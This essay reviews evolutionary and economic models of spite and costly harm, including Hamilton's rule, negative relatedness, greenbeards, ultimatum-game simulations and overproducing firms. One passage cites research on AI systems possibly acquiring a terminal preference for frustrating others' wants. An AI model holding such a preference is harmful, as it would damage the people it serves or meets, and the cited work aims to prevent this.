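# The Evolution of Spite and Costly Harm to Competitors

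## What counts as spite, and what only looks like it

In evolutionary biology, spite is behavior that harms both the individual who does it and another individual. W. D. Hamilton at first thought that natural selection could never favor it. He changed his mind after discussions with George Price, a population geneticist, and in 1970 and 1971 published conditions under which spite could spread, as Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) recount in *Spite*. Economists have since looked for spite in laboratory games where people pay to destroy each other's money, and some AI researchers now ask whether training could produce it in machines.

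In certain parasitic wasps, an egg divides asexually into many larvae, which grow up inside a caterpillar. A small portion of them become soldiers, which never reproduce. Soldiers seek out and kill other larvae, preferring those less related to themselves, according to *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game*, a psychology paper that borrows the example. Selection keeps traits whose carriers leave more descendants, so one would expect it to have eliminated soldiers long ago. Part of the answer is that the soldier's clone-mates get the food the dead larvae would have eaten, but it takes some theory to explain how that benefit could preserve the trait.

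Payoff is what an individual gets from an interaction, in food, money, points or reward. Fitness is the number of its offspring, or copies, that survive into the next generation. Patel, West and Biernaskie count offspring that reach adulthood in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, because a parent gains nothing from producing many eggs if the young have nowhere to grow up.

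West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, add two conditions. Costs and benefits are counted over a whole lifetime, and they are absolute, meaning they are measured against what the actor would otherwise have had, not against its neighbors' results. Their arithmetic for helping shows how easy it is to misapply the second condition. One member of a pair contributes x to something that returns 3x, split evenly. The contributor gets back 1.5x, a net gain of 0.5x, while the idle partner gains 1.5x. Compared with its partner, the contributor seems to have made a sacrifice, but it has gained, and the trait can spread for that reason alone. Harm can be misjudged in the same way. Someone who gives up 1 to make a rival lose 3 is 2 further ahead of that rival but 1 worse off than before.

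Hamilton's classification sorts social acts by their effect on the lifetime fitness of the two parties.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: an animal helps rear another's young, and the larger group feeds or survives better | Selfishness: a male bowerbird wrecks a rival's bower |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: an insect worker forgoes offspring and raises the queen's | Spite: a wasp larva becomes a soldier and kills less related larvae |

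The top row is easy to explain, because the actor leaves more offspring by acting. The bottom row is harder, and biologists have spent far more effort on its left-hand cell, altruism. West and Gardner, in *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards*, give the sterile workers of social insects as the extreme case. Definitions of spite differ slightly. Foster and colleagues also include harmful acts that don't reduce the actor's own reproduction. Their definition covers red fire ant workers that carry a certain gene and kill queens that lack it, since the workers are sterile and have no offspring to lose. One could say the same of the wasp soldier, which gave up reproduction when it became a soldier.

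### Three questions under one word

People call an act spiteful for three different reasons: it left the actor worse off at the time, it lowered the actor's lifetime fitness, or the actor wanted the other to suffer.

An act is costly harm if it lowers the payoffs of both the actor and the target. Literary Hub's *On Spite* summarizes the definitions of the psychologist David Marcus, who prefers this "strong" sense of spite to weaker ones in which the actor only risks a loss or fails to benefit. The personal cost helps separate spite from other hostile or sadistic behavior.

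Costly harm need not lower the actor's lifetime fitness, though. Shortly before pupating, larvae of the mosquito *Toxorhynchites* kill the other larvae around them and leave the bodies uneaten. Hamilton suggested they do this because a pupa is helpless and any larva left alive nearby might eat it, an explanation that Foster and colleagues list among several similar ones. On this explanation, the killing uses energy but makes the killer more likely to survive, so it counts as selfish rather than spiteful.

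A person can have a spiteful motive even when acting on it costs them nothing. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at zero cost, in a way the victims could not recognize as spite. Most either avoided harm or did as much as they could. This is decent evidence that some of them had a spiteful preference, but the harm wasn't costly, and we can learn almost nothing about fitness from it.

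Writers on human and machine behavior mostly define spite in terms of motive. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish evolutionary spite from psychological spite. In psychological spite, both sides are harmed in the short term, the spiteful party may or may not benefit later, and harm to the other side is an end in itself. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, do not require the harm to be mutual. They define spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. This includes a taste for vengeance but not punishment used because it works. They focus on preferences because they expect an AI system's preferences to be more stable than other parts of its behavior.

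### Competition, punishment and defense

In ordinary competition, the harm is a by-product. A bakery that sells better bread takes customers from the one across the street, but it would benefit just as much from customers who were new to the market. The natural test for spite is whether the harm continues when the actor no longer gains anything by it.

It is hard to tell whether an animal loses by harming another, because the gain may arrive late or go to the actor's young. Gulls sometimes kill a neighbor's chicks without eating them, which looks like a pure loss, but the dead chicks would have competed with the killer's own. Foster and colleagues list over a dozen behaviors that have been called spiteful but probably benefit the actor. They think vertebrates are especially hard to judge, because an animal that is not breeding now may breed later.

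Defending a territory larger than the owner needs is another example. Several biologists called this spite because they thought the owner was shutting others out at its own expense. Patel and colleagues reworked the model behind this idea and found that the owner's offspring face less competition for space. This benefits the owner enough to make the behavior selfish, though it can still be very harmful.

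Punishment depends on what the target did and changes what the target does next. The standard definition, which Raihani and Bshary (2019) quote in *Punishment*, has three steps: one individual cheats and lowers its partner's payoff; the partner accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff; the cheat then cooperates more, so the punisher gains overall. If the third step can't happen, this account doesn't explain why the partner would take the second. The informative cases are therefore those where the parties will never meet again or the target will never learn of the penalty.

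Several studies found more punishment in the last round of a game than in earlier ones, even though punishment at that point can no longer improve a partner's behavior in the game. Raihani and Bshary conclude that much punishment is competitive and serves to close or reverse a gap in payoffs.

A well-known reply is that human psychology may have evolved where encounters were seldom anonymous or final, so people in a laboratory act as if their choices had future consequences. This could partly explain the one-shot results. It explains the last-round results less well, because people do respond to the end of the game, but not in the direction that deterrence predicts.

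A person may also harm one offender to deter others, which can work even if that offender never reforms. Researchers can test for this by varying whether others will learn of the punishment. Raihani and Bshary cite a two-player helping game in which people spent more on punishment when future partners would hear of it, and those partners were more helpful to players with a punitive reputation. Harm that continues when neither the target nor anyone else can find out is much harder to explain as a warning.

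Self-defense depends on a threat, so the test is to take the threat away. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* contains a small model that separates the motives. Two players decide simultaneously whether to destroy part of the other's money. For a given player, the net satisfaction from destroying is

S + Rα − c,

where c is the cost of destroying, α is how strongly the player expects the other to attack, R is the wish to pay back an expected attack, and S is the enjoyment of destruction itself. The player destroys when the sum is above zero. If a player is sure that the other will do nothing, α is zero and only S is left to outweigh the cost. (Because the choices are simultaneous, destroying doesn't protect anything even when α is high. R is closer to retaliation in advance than to defense proper.)

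*Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello) found that captive chimpanzees knocked food away from a chimpanzee that had stolen it from them, but did not do so merely because the outcome left them worse off. In the ultimatum game, which is played with people, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that some people who refused unfair offers also punished norm violators when they were only bystanders, while others did not. The researchers called the second group spiteful, partly because its members also behaved selfishly in other games.

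A clean test for malice would be anonymous, one-shot and unprovoked, and the harm would be costly to the person doing it, with nothing to gain later. Watson and colleagues came close with an experiment in which participants could give up one point to raise or lower a stranger's score by three, and the stranger had no chance to respond. Many earlier experiments had offered only a choice between harming and doing nothing, which may push people who want to do something toward harm. When participants could also choose to help, as they could here, the overall tendency was toward altruism.

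Even a clear result would settle only the question of motive, because a disposition to harm strangers might still have increased the lifetime reproductive success of those who had it. Punishment can also fit more than one category in Hamilton's table. West and colleagues point out that it can be selfish, if it makes the punisher's group more cooperative; altruistic, if the reformed cheat then helps the punisher's relatives; or spiteful, if it weakens competitors of those relatives.

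### The Prisoner's Delight

The Prisoner's Delight, a simple two-player game used in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019), captures the puzzle of costly harm. Each player is either social, and does no harm, or spiteful, and gives up c of its own payoff to reduce the other's by b. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets.

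| | Other is social | Other is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | b + c (4) | c (1) |
| **Spiteful** | b (3) | 0 (0) |

Whatever the other player does, a player's payoff is exactly c higher if it is social than if it harms, so a player who cares only about its own payoff will never choose harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player can raise its own payoff by defecting, even though both are worse off when both defect.

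In a Nash equilibrium, no party can raise its own payoff by changing its choice alone. Two social players are in equilibrium because either would drop from 4 to 3 by turning spiteful. If both are spiteful, either could go from 0 to 1 by stopping, so mutual spite is not an equilibrium.

Evolutionary stability is the corresponding idea for populations, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a rare mutant with a different strategy leaves fewer offspring and dies out. If payoff translates directly into offspring and partners meet at random in a very large population, a spiteful mutant among social residents earns 3 to their 4 and disappears, while a social mutant among spiteful residents earns 1 to their 0 and spreads. Absolute payoff alone therefore can't explain spite.

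But in a single mixed pair, the spiteful player gets 3 points and the social player gets 1. The spiteful player has given up one point and finished two points ahead, which would be worthwhile under any process that rewarded outscoring one's partner.

Smead and Forber also consider players who discriminate, harming only those with a different strategy. These players earn the full payoff of 4 with each other, while a social newcomer earns 1 because everyone it meets harms it. A population of them is evolutionarily stable, and its members rarely have to harm anyone, but they must somehow recognize their own kind.

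### Hamilton's rule

The game counts only what happens to the individual, whereas a gene can also gain or lose through its copies in other bodies. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, called the quantity that includes these effects inclusive fitness. The condition now known as Hamilton's rule says that a trait spreads when

−C + RB > 0.

C is the lifetime fitness cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness. R measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the actor's genes than a member of a reference group is. For full siblings R is one half, so help that costs the actor one offspring spreads if it gives a sibling more than two.

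In spite, the cost to the actor (C) is positive and the benefit to the recipient (B) is negative. Selection favors a trait when RB is greater than C, so spite can be favored only if relatedness (R) is negative too, meaning the victim is less likely than an average member of the reference group to carry the actor's genes. If the actor loses one offspring and the victim loses four, R must be below −0.25.

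Patel and colleagues insist that C include every benefit the actor gets from the harm, such as the room a dead rival leaves for the actor's young. If these benefits exceed what the actor loses by causing the harm, −C is positive and the harm can spread even when R is zero. The harm is then selfish, even if it looked wasteful at the time.

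## Models in which harm falls on less related individuals

George Price read Hamilton's 1964 study in a London library after sailing to England in November 1967, according to the magazine profile *Death of an Altruist*. Hamilton had thought of relatedness as the share of genes in common, which can't be negative. Price rebuilt the theory on correlations, which allowed relatedness to fall below zero. According to the blog post *enter george price* (2012), Price pointed out that a gene could also spread if its carriers killed the members of the population least related to them.

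In 1970 Hamilton published a version of the theory that measures the recipient's relatedness against the population average, so relatedness can be negative. Selection depends on a gene's share of the next generation, and that share rises when an individual unlikely to carry the gene fails to breed.

### Deriving negative relatedness

Patel and colleagues derive the modern form of the rule from three parties: the actor, the victims, and bystanders who escape harm and then face less competition. The number of places in the next generation is fixed, so one party's loss is another's gain:

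−C + B1 + B2 = 0.

Here −C is the effect on the actor's own fitness, B1 the effect on the victims (a negative number) and B2 the effect on the bystanders. Let Q1 be the probability that the actor and a random victim share identical genes, and Q2 the same probability for a bystander. Weighting each effect by similarity to the actor gives the total effect on the gene, which spreads if

−C + B1Q1 + B2Q2 > 0.

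Because the effects sum to zero, C − B1 can replace B2. Collecting terms gives

−C(1 − Q2) + B1(Q1 − Q2) > 0,

and dividing by 1 − Q2 turns this into Hamilton's rule:

−C + R1B1 > 0, where R1 = (Q1 − Q2)/(1 − Q2).

The bystanders have become the reference group. R1 is negative whenever the victims resemble the actor less than the bystanders do.

Suppose Q1 is 0.25 and Q2 is 0.5, and the actor gives up one surviving offspring to deprive the victim of three. R1 is −0.25/0.5, or −0.5. The rule gives −1 + (−0.5)(−3) = +0.5, so the trait spreads. The bystanders take the four vacated places, and they are similar enough to the actor that their gain outweighs both losses. If the victim lost fewer than two offspring, the trait would die out.

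The more closely related the bystanders are to the actor, the less the victim has to be harmed for selection to favor the sacrifice. If Q2 were 0.9, R1 would be −6.5, and selection would favor the same sacrifice even if the victim lost only a sixth of an offspring. If all the bystanders were clones of the actor, the size of the sacrifice would no longer matter, because every place the actor gave up would go to an identical copy. A wasp soldier surrounded by its clone-mates is roughly in this position.

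When the actor harms others at random, Q1 equals Q2 and R1 is zero, so only selfish harm can spread. Hamilton instead measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor. In a population of N, the actor's relatedness to a random other member is then −1/(N − 1). Biologists have disputed whether harm that spreads because of this negative relatedness is spite.

The derivation assumes that the gene has small, additive effects and, more importantly, that other individuals can use what the victim loses. If a killing frees no food or space for bystanders, B2 is zero and selection acts against the gene, even if the victim was very unlike the actor.

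### Wilson's version

E. O. Wilson gave a different account of spite in 1975, in which a gene for spite spreads if the harm benefits one of the actor's relatives enough to compensate. Later writers, including Foster and colleagues, treated this "Wilsonian" spite as a separate mechanism from Hamilton's.

Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter argue in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that spite and altruism have the same effects on fitness. They start from the same sum as above but eliminate the victims instead of the bystanders. In the numerical example, the bystanders' relatedness to the actor, measured against the victims, is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third. The bystanders gain four places, so the rule gives −1 + 4/3 = +1/3. This differs from the +0.5 found earlier only because the reference group has changed. The two calculations always give the same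 sign, so any act that is spiteful toward one group is altruistic toward another.

They illustrate this with four adults, two gray and two white, who would each have produced two young. In one version, a gray adult gives up one of its young to destroy both of a white adult's, which leaves three gray young and two white. In the other, it gives up one to help the other gray adult raise five instead of two, which leaves six gray and four white. In both versions only four young survive, and the gray family can expect 60 percent of those four places.

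This settles the question of fitness, at least while population size is steady. Killing and feeding are still different behaviors, and Lehmann and colleagues accept that separate words may be useful for describing them.

They also work through a case in which one kind of attack changes category. The population consists of very many groups of N breeding adults, and each juvenile moves to another group with probability m. Carriers of the gene can tell who was born elsewhere, and harm only those juveniles. If C is the cost and D the damage, the trait spreads when

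C/D < (1 − m)² / (N[1 − (1 − m)²]).

Solving the model's equations for groups of five and a cost of 0.15 per unit of damage shows that the attacks are selfish when fewer than about 19 percent of juveniles migrate, because enough of the vacated places go to the attackers' own family. Between about 19 and 35 percent, that family loses on balance, but related families in the group gain enough to keep the trait going, which makes it spite. Above about 35 percent, the trait disappears. An observer would therefore need to know what share of juveniles migrate to tell whether the attacks were spiteful.

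### How an actor could recognize whom to harm

To direct harm at less related individuals, the actor needs some way to identify them. Birthplace is enough in the model of migrating juveniles. An actor can also compare others with itself, for instance by smell, and attack those that don't match. Individuals that match are probably family and therefore similar across the whole genome. But such cues tend to become less useful over time. Individuals with a common scent are attacked less often, so the scent becomes even more common until it no longer distinguishes anyone.

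In 1964, Hamilton imagined a more direct method, in which a single gene, or a tightly linked cluster, gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them notice the mark in others and treat those others better. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the mark, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. Carriers need not be family, since they only have to share this gene.

A greenbeard can also work by harming individuals without the mark. Gardner and West, in *Greenbeards*, calculate how negative the relatedness is. If carriers make up a proportion p of the population, their relatedness to each other at this gene is 1. Average relatedness across the population is zero by definition, so p × 1 + (1 − p) × r = 0, and a carrier's relatedness to a noncarrier is

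r = −p/(1 − p).

A carrier's relatedness to noncarriers is −1 when half the population carries the greenbeard gene but only about −0.11 when a tenth does, so the gene spreads less easily when it is rare. If carriers bear a cost only when they meet a noncarrier, the damage must be more than (1 − p)/p times the cost, where p is the proportion of carriers. That threshold is 9 when a tenth of the population carries the gene and 1 when half does. If carriers bear the cost in every encounter, as bacteria do when they release a toxin to which fellow carriers are immune, the threshold is 1/p, or 10 and 2 in the same populations. A new mutation, with p close to zero, would have to do an extremely large amount of damage relative to its cost.

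A spiteful greenbeard gene could still begin to spread in a population divided into local groups, because a gene that is very rare in the species may be common among its carriers' neighbors. Gardner and West find that, in large groups with few migrants, a greenbeard whose carriers lose fitness only when they meet noncarriers can invade if the damage to the victim is more than 1 + 2M times the carrier's loss, where M is the average number of migrants a group receives per generation. With one migrant per generation, the damage must be more than three times the loss, or four times if carriers lose fitness in every encounter.

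Cheats are a more lasting problem. An individual with the mark but without the behavior, a "falsebeard", escapes attack and pays nothing, so it does better than a true greenbeard however common either of them is. Greenbeards should therefore last only where mutation can't easily separate the mark from the behavior. Gardner and West think this likeliest in microbes, and they doubt that greenbeards matter much in humans. Success also hides them, since once everyone carries the gene there is nobody left to harm. (In fire ants and toxin-producing bacteria, other forces keep noncarriers around.)

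### When unlike types meet more often than chance

Spite doesn't require genes for recognition, or genes at all. It is enough that harm falls disproportionately on those who don't practice it. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, use the term negative assortment for populations in which unlike types meet more often than they would by chance. In their model, an individual meets a different type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A strategy of paying c to inflict a harm of h then spreads when

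r > c/h.

The Prisoner's Delight shows how this result arises. Suppose a spiteful player gives up 1 in every encounter to make its partner lose 3. Its probability of having a social partner is higher than a social player's by exactly r, and a social partner does not inflict the loss of 3. Spite therefore does better when 3r is greater than 1, or r is above one third. It then takes over completely, and everyone's payoff falls from 4 to 0.

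Forber and Smead keep r constant for simplicity, and they acknowledge that real assortment may vary with how common each type is. A constant r is a demanding assumption when one type is rare. Suppose one player in a thousand is spiteful. For the other 999 to spend a third of their encounters with that player, it would need more than 300 times as many encounters as each of them. The assumption is therefore more plausible when both types are fairly common than when spite is first emerging.

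### Spite and fair offers in the ultimatum game

Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is costly harm, because the responder gives up a small share to deprive the proposer of a large one. Forber and Smead simplified the game so that proposers offer either half or a tenth. Greedy players offer a tenth and accept anything. Spiteful players offer a tenth but refuse a tenth themselves. Lenient players offer half and accept anything, while strict players offer half and refuse a tenth. Each strategy's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

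The table gives the results of 10,000 simulated populations with random starting mixtures. In the last column, one offspring in a thousand has a randomly chosen strategy.

| Negative assortment (r) | Populations that end up all greedy | Fair offers, no mutation | Fair offers, with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 44% | 27% |

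The change between 0.10 and 0.15 follows from the rule r > c/h. A player who refuses a tenth gives up 0.1 and deprives the proposer of 0.9, so spiteful players can invade a greedy population once r exceeds one ninth, or about 0.11. A player who refuses half loses as much as the proposer, so spiteful players gain nothing by doing so. Lenient players can therefore persist alongside spiteful ones.

By Forber and Smead's formula, spiteful players make up 54 percent of this mixture when r is 0.15 and 74 percent when it is 0.30, which is why fair offers decline again in the last row. Many offers are unfair, and spiteful players refuse each other's, but no one is enforcing a norm. The result also depends on the game. If both players make their demands simultaneously and get nothing when the demands add up to too much, negative assortment has no such effect, and meetings between like types promote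 fair division instead.

Other work gives the idea some support. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (Zhang and Fu, 2018) added strategies one at a time to a contest between fair and selfish players, and found that spitefulness promoted fairness while altruism inhibited it. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) found that among real players, both fair-minded and spiteful people refused offers, but the result can't show how either group came about.

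Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, obtained spite in a model without assortment, where players meet at random and some are prejudiced. A prejudiced player raises low offers to other prejudiced players and lowers high demands on them by an amount e, and treats everyone else worse. All offers and demands stay between 0.1 and 0.5 of the sum. In populations of 100 under strong selection, the strategy of offering little and demanding much stayed rare until e reached 0.2, then jumped to about half the population, by which point nearly everyone was prejudiced.

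Prejudiced players begin to reach agreement with each other at the threshold, e = 0.2. Two of them with the spiteful strategy offer each other 0.1 + e and demand 0.5 − e, so at this value the offer meets the demand. Under the model's payoff rules, prejudiced players above the threshold never refuse each other, though many of their deals with outsiders still fail. This makes them much like the discriminating players in the Prisoner's Delight, who harm only other types. A population made up almost entirely of these players therefore contains many spiteful strategies but very little actual harm.

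The researchers report that the jump disappeared when they kept the hostility to outsiders but removed the favoritism. This makes sense because spiteful players would then keep refusing each other. The model leaves out repeated encounters and players who only pretend to be prejudiced. Such impostors could undermine the result, as falsebeards undermine a greenbeard.

*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models two players who meet repeatedly to divide the harvest from a resource that one of them owns. An accepted offer depletes the resource, while a refusal lets it regrow. Fair deals prevailed and spite stayed low when the resource recovered quickly even under harvesting. When it recovered only after a failed deal, large populations whose members expected many more rounds went through a cycle. While the resource was depleted, a low offer met a high demand and was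 refused, so the resource recovered. The players then split the full harvest equally, which depleted the resource again.

The refusals are doubtful examples of spite because they make a larger harvest possible in the next round. Two players in this cycle get a full harvest every second round. Patient players do better this way than by splitting the poor harvest equally every round, provided the poor harvest is less than half the full one. In that case, refusing is costly harm in the round where it happens but benefits the refuser over the whole game. In the model, players also have full knowledge of the resource's condition, which has only two levels, and can respond only to their partner's latest move.

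### Networks in which players choose their partners

Forber and Smead assumed negative assortment in their model. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), Fulker, Forber and colleagues asked whether it could arise from people's choices. They simulated 50 agents playing the Prisoner's Delight over a million rounds. In each round, every agent visits one other and becomes more likely to return to those who gave it a good payoff. Occasionally, an agent compares its average payoff per encounter with another agent's and copies that agent's strategy if the other did better.

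All agents, including spiteful ones, learn to visit social agents. Few agents visit a spiteful agent, so nearly all its encounters are with social partners it chose. A social agent can also choose whom to visit, but it can't turn away visitors, some of whom are spiteful. Its average payoff falls below that of the spiteful agents, and it may end up copying them.

In a simplified version, each agent visits one other, and payoffs are scaled so that two social agents get 1 each, which makes b + c equal to 1. A lone spiteful agent visits a social one and gets b. On average, its victim has three encounters, two with social agents and one with the attacker, for a mean payoff of (2 + c)/3. Spite spreads when b is larger than this mean, or 3b − c > 2, so the harm to the victim must be more than three times the cost to the attacker.

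At that point, the average assortment in any network of four or more agents is slightly positive, meaning that agents meet their own type slightly more often than they would by chance. Under the rule r > c/h, spite should therefore fail. Fulker and colleagues conclude that a single average for the whole population is not enough to predict whether spite succeeds, because spiteful agents can meet mostly social agents while social agents also meet mostly each other.

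The result holds only if agents learn one-sided ties. If being visited also strengthened the host's tie to the visitor, the two patterns could not form together. Spite also failed to take over when agents forgot old ties too slowly, because they kept returning to former friends who had turned spiteful.

How agents choose whom to copy matters even more. When agents copied those with the highest total payoff, spite died out quickly, because popular social agents have many more encounters and so accumulate more payoff. How many offspring an animal has depends on all the food it gets, not its average per meeting, so the model fits the spread of habits by imitation better than it fits natural selection. In a version where successful strategies reproduce in proportion to their success, spite still emerged fairly often, though less regularly.

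## Models of small populations, where selection rewards relative payoff

In most of the models above, harmful behavior spreads because its victims are unlike the actor. In a small population it can spread even if the actor picks victims at random, because the actor is one of only a few competitors for the places that open up.

Suppose five animals each collect 20 units of food, and their young compete for five places in the next generation. Each parent's share of the places is proportional to its food, so each has one surviving offspring on average. One of them, a mutant, then uses 1 unit to destroy 10 units belonging to a random neighbor. The mutant has 19 units left, and the other four have 70 between them, or 17.5 on average. The mutant's payoff has fallen by 1 unit, but its fitness, measured as expected surviving offspring, has risen from 1 to 5 × 19/89, or about 1.07.

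More generally, let the mutant pay 1 to cost a random opponent h in a population of N. Its own payoff changes by −1, and the average payoff of the others changes by −h/(N − 1). It comes out ahead when

h > N − 1.

With h = 10, the mutant ends up with a higher payoff than the others in a population of 5, because it loses 1 while they lose 2.5 on average. In a population of 21 it still loses 1, but the others lose only 0.5 on average, so selection acts against the trait.

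When h is above the threshold, the advantage doesn't shrink as the trait becomes common. Harmers and harmless individuals suffer the same attacks, except that a harmer never attacks itself. In the group of five, a harmer therefore avoids losing 2.5 units on average, however many of the others attack, and uses 1 unit to attack. When all five attack, each has 9 units of food instead of 20 and still expects one surviving offspring. An animal that stopped would have 1 more unit, but each of its opponents would have 2.5 more, so it would leave fewer offspring than they do.

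This assumes a fixed number of places. If there were room for all the young that the food could support, 19 units of food would produce fewer young than 20. A single mutant in a population of five will also often die out by chance, despite a 7 percent advantage.

In the Prisoner's Delight, where a spiteful player gives up c to deprive its partner of b, the same reasoning shows that spite has the advantage when b > c(N − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds only in populations of two or three. Spite invades more easily when social players have more to offer each other, because there is more to withhold. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, treats this as a problem for explaining how helpful behavior evolved.

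### Stable strategies in a finite population

The original theory of evolutionary stability assumed an infinite population, in which mutants and residents face the same mix of opponents. In a finite population, a lone mutant faces only residents, while each resident sometimes faces the mutant. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, recounts biologists' finding that mutants could invade finite populations that were stable under the original definition.

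Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, revised the definition. Suppose everyone uses strategy s except one mutant, who uses m. The strategy s is a finite-population ESS if, for every possible m,

mutant's payoff ≤ average payoff of the other N − 1 individuals.

The left side minus the right side is the mutant's relative payoff. A "mutant" that also uses s gets the same payoff as everyone else, so its relative payoff is zero. Under the condition, no other strategy does better than zero, so s maximizes an individual's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others when the others use s. A stable population therefore behaves as if its members were trying to get ahead of each other, whether or not any of them has such a motive.

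A strategy can satisfy this condition without being a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, give the example of a team whose output depends on its least diligent member. Suppose each member receives 2 for every unit of the lowest effort on the team and loses 1 for every unit of their own effort. If all of them supply 10 units, each earns 10. A member who stops working earns 0, so members who care only about their own payoff will keep working. But if one does stop, the others earn −10, far less than the one who stopped. Every common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, but only zero effort is a finite-population ESS.

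According to Schaffer, this kind of spitefulness increases as the population gets smaller. It can often be ignored in very large populations, but Neill found exceptions where a mutant can harm residents without lowering its own payoff. In one game, residents earn 2 with each other. A mutant also earns 2 with a resident, but the resident then gets 0. However large the population, the residents' average is slightly below 2, so the mutant earns more than they do. Mutants earn −1 with each other, which stops their spread at three individuals.

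Even three mutants in a population of a million can matter. If a different mutant arrives that does extremely well when it meets the first kind, the two kinds together can replace the residents.

### Firms that overproduce

Economists have long defended the assumption that firms maximize profit by arguing that firms that don't will fail. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this argument can be wrong when firms are large enough to affect the market price. A firm that departs from profit maximization reduces its own chance of survival, but if it reduces its competitors' chances even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

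In a simple example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, each makes 30 units. The table shows what happens when one firm, and then the other, produces more.

| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
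| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 45 | 40 | 15 | 225 | 200 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | −250 | −225 |

When A raises its output from 30 to 40 units, it loses 100 in profit and B loses 300. Both firms earn the same margin on each unit, so the firm that sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. If B copies A, profits fall to 400 each, and A can get ahead again by expanding further. Expanding stops giving an advantage at 45 units each, where price equals cost and neither firm makes a profit, because beyond that point the larger firm loses more.

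Economists call this the Walrasian, or perfectly competitive, outcome. They normally expect it in markets with so many small firms that none can influence the price. Here two large firms reach it because each can hurt the other by influencing the price.

Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, obtained the result from imitation, without any firms dying. Firms in the model copy the output that earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally try one at random. In the long run, they all produce the Walrasian output. Alós-Ferrer and Ania explain why this outcome lasts. If two firms each make 30 units and one tries 45, it earns 675 to its rival's 450, and the rival copies it. If both make 45, a firm that tries any other output does worse than its rival, so the rival doesn't copy it.

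They also show that the result extends to many other situations in which people's payoffs depend on their own action and on everyone's total. One example is a shared operation with diminishing returns, where several people contribute work or money and divide the output in proportion to what each put in. Rational selfish contributors already put in too much, because each ignores the loss to the others. Selection on relative payoff makes this worse, and under simple conditions they keep adding inputs until the average return just covers the cost.

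The outcome depends on how individuals choose whom to copy. In the group of five animals, the mutant did better than the average of the others, but the three it didn't attack did better still, with 20 units to its 19. If everyone copied the single best performer after one attack, they would copy one of those three bystanders. A firm that overproduces lowers the price for every rival at once, so its market has no bystanders, and adding firms doesn't protect them the way adding animals to the group does. With three firms, the Walrasian output is 30 each, and profit is still zero.

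In theory, even the slightest difference in fixed costs can break the imitation result, as Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) found in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. Suppose A's fixed costs are 2 lower than B's and both firms make 45 units. If A cuts back to 44, the price rises to 11, and A earns 44 before fixed costs while B earns 45. A is still 1 ahead after fixed costs, so B copies the cut, not realizing that A's lead comes from its lower fixed costs. If firms experiment in small enough steps, output can drift far up or down. In simulations of three firms, a cost advantage for one of them raised total profits by more than a third. In the researchers' laboratory tests, however, results were close to the original prediction even when costs differed.

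### When outsiders are part of the comparison

Firms can also compare themselves with firms in other markets. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, considers N firms divided among identical markets with n firms in each. A mutant firm's overproduction hurts the n − 1 rivals in its own market and doesn't affect the N − n firms in other markets, but the average it has to beat includes all of them.

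Suppose there are two separate markets like the one above, with two firms in each. All four firms make 30 units, and then one, the mutant, raises its output to 40. It earns 800, its direct rival earns 600, and the two firms in the other market still earn 900 each. The other three therefore average 800, the same as the mutant, so it no longer has an advantage. Smaller increases still give it an advantage; at 35 units, it earns 875 and the others average 850.

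Ireland derives the outcome for any number of markets. If p is the price, c the cost per unit and ε the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent, the stable markup is

(p − c)/p = (N − n) / [n(N − 1)ε].

When all the firms are in one market, N equals n and the markup is zero. As the number of outside firms grows, the markup approaches 1/(nε), the usual result for firms that maximize profit. Applied to the two-firm markets, the formula gives these outcomes:

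| Number of two-firm markets compared | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 33.75 | 759 |
| 5 | 31.2 | 863 |
| Very many | 30 | 900 |

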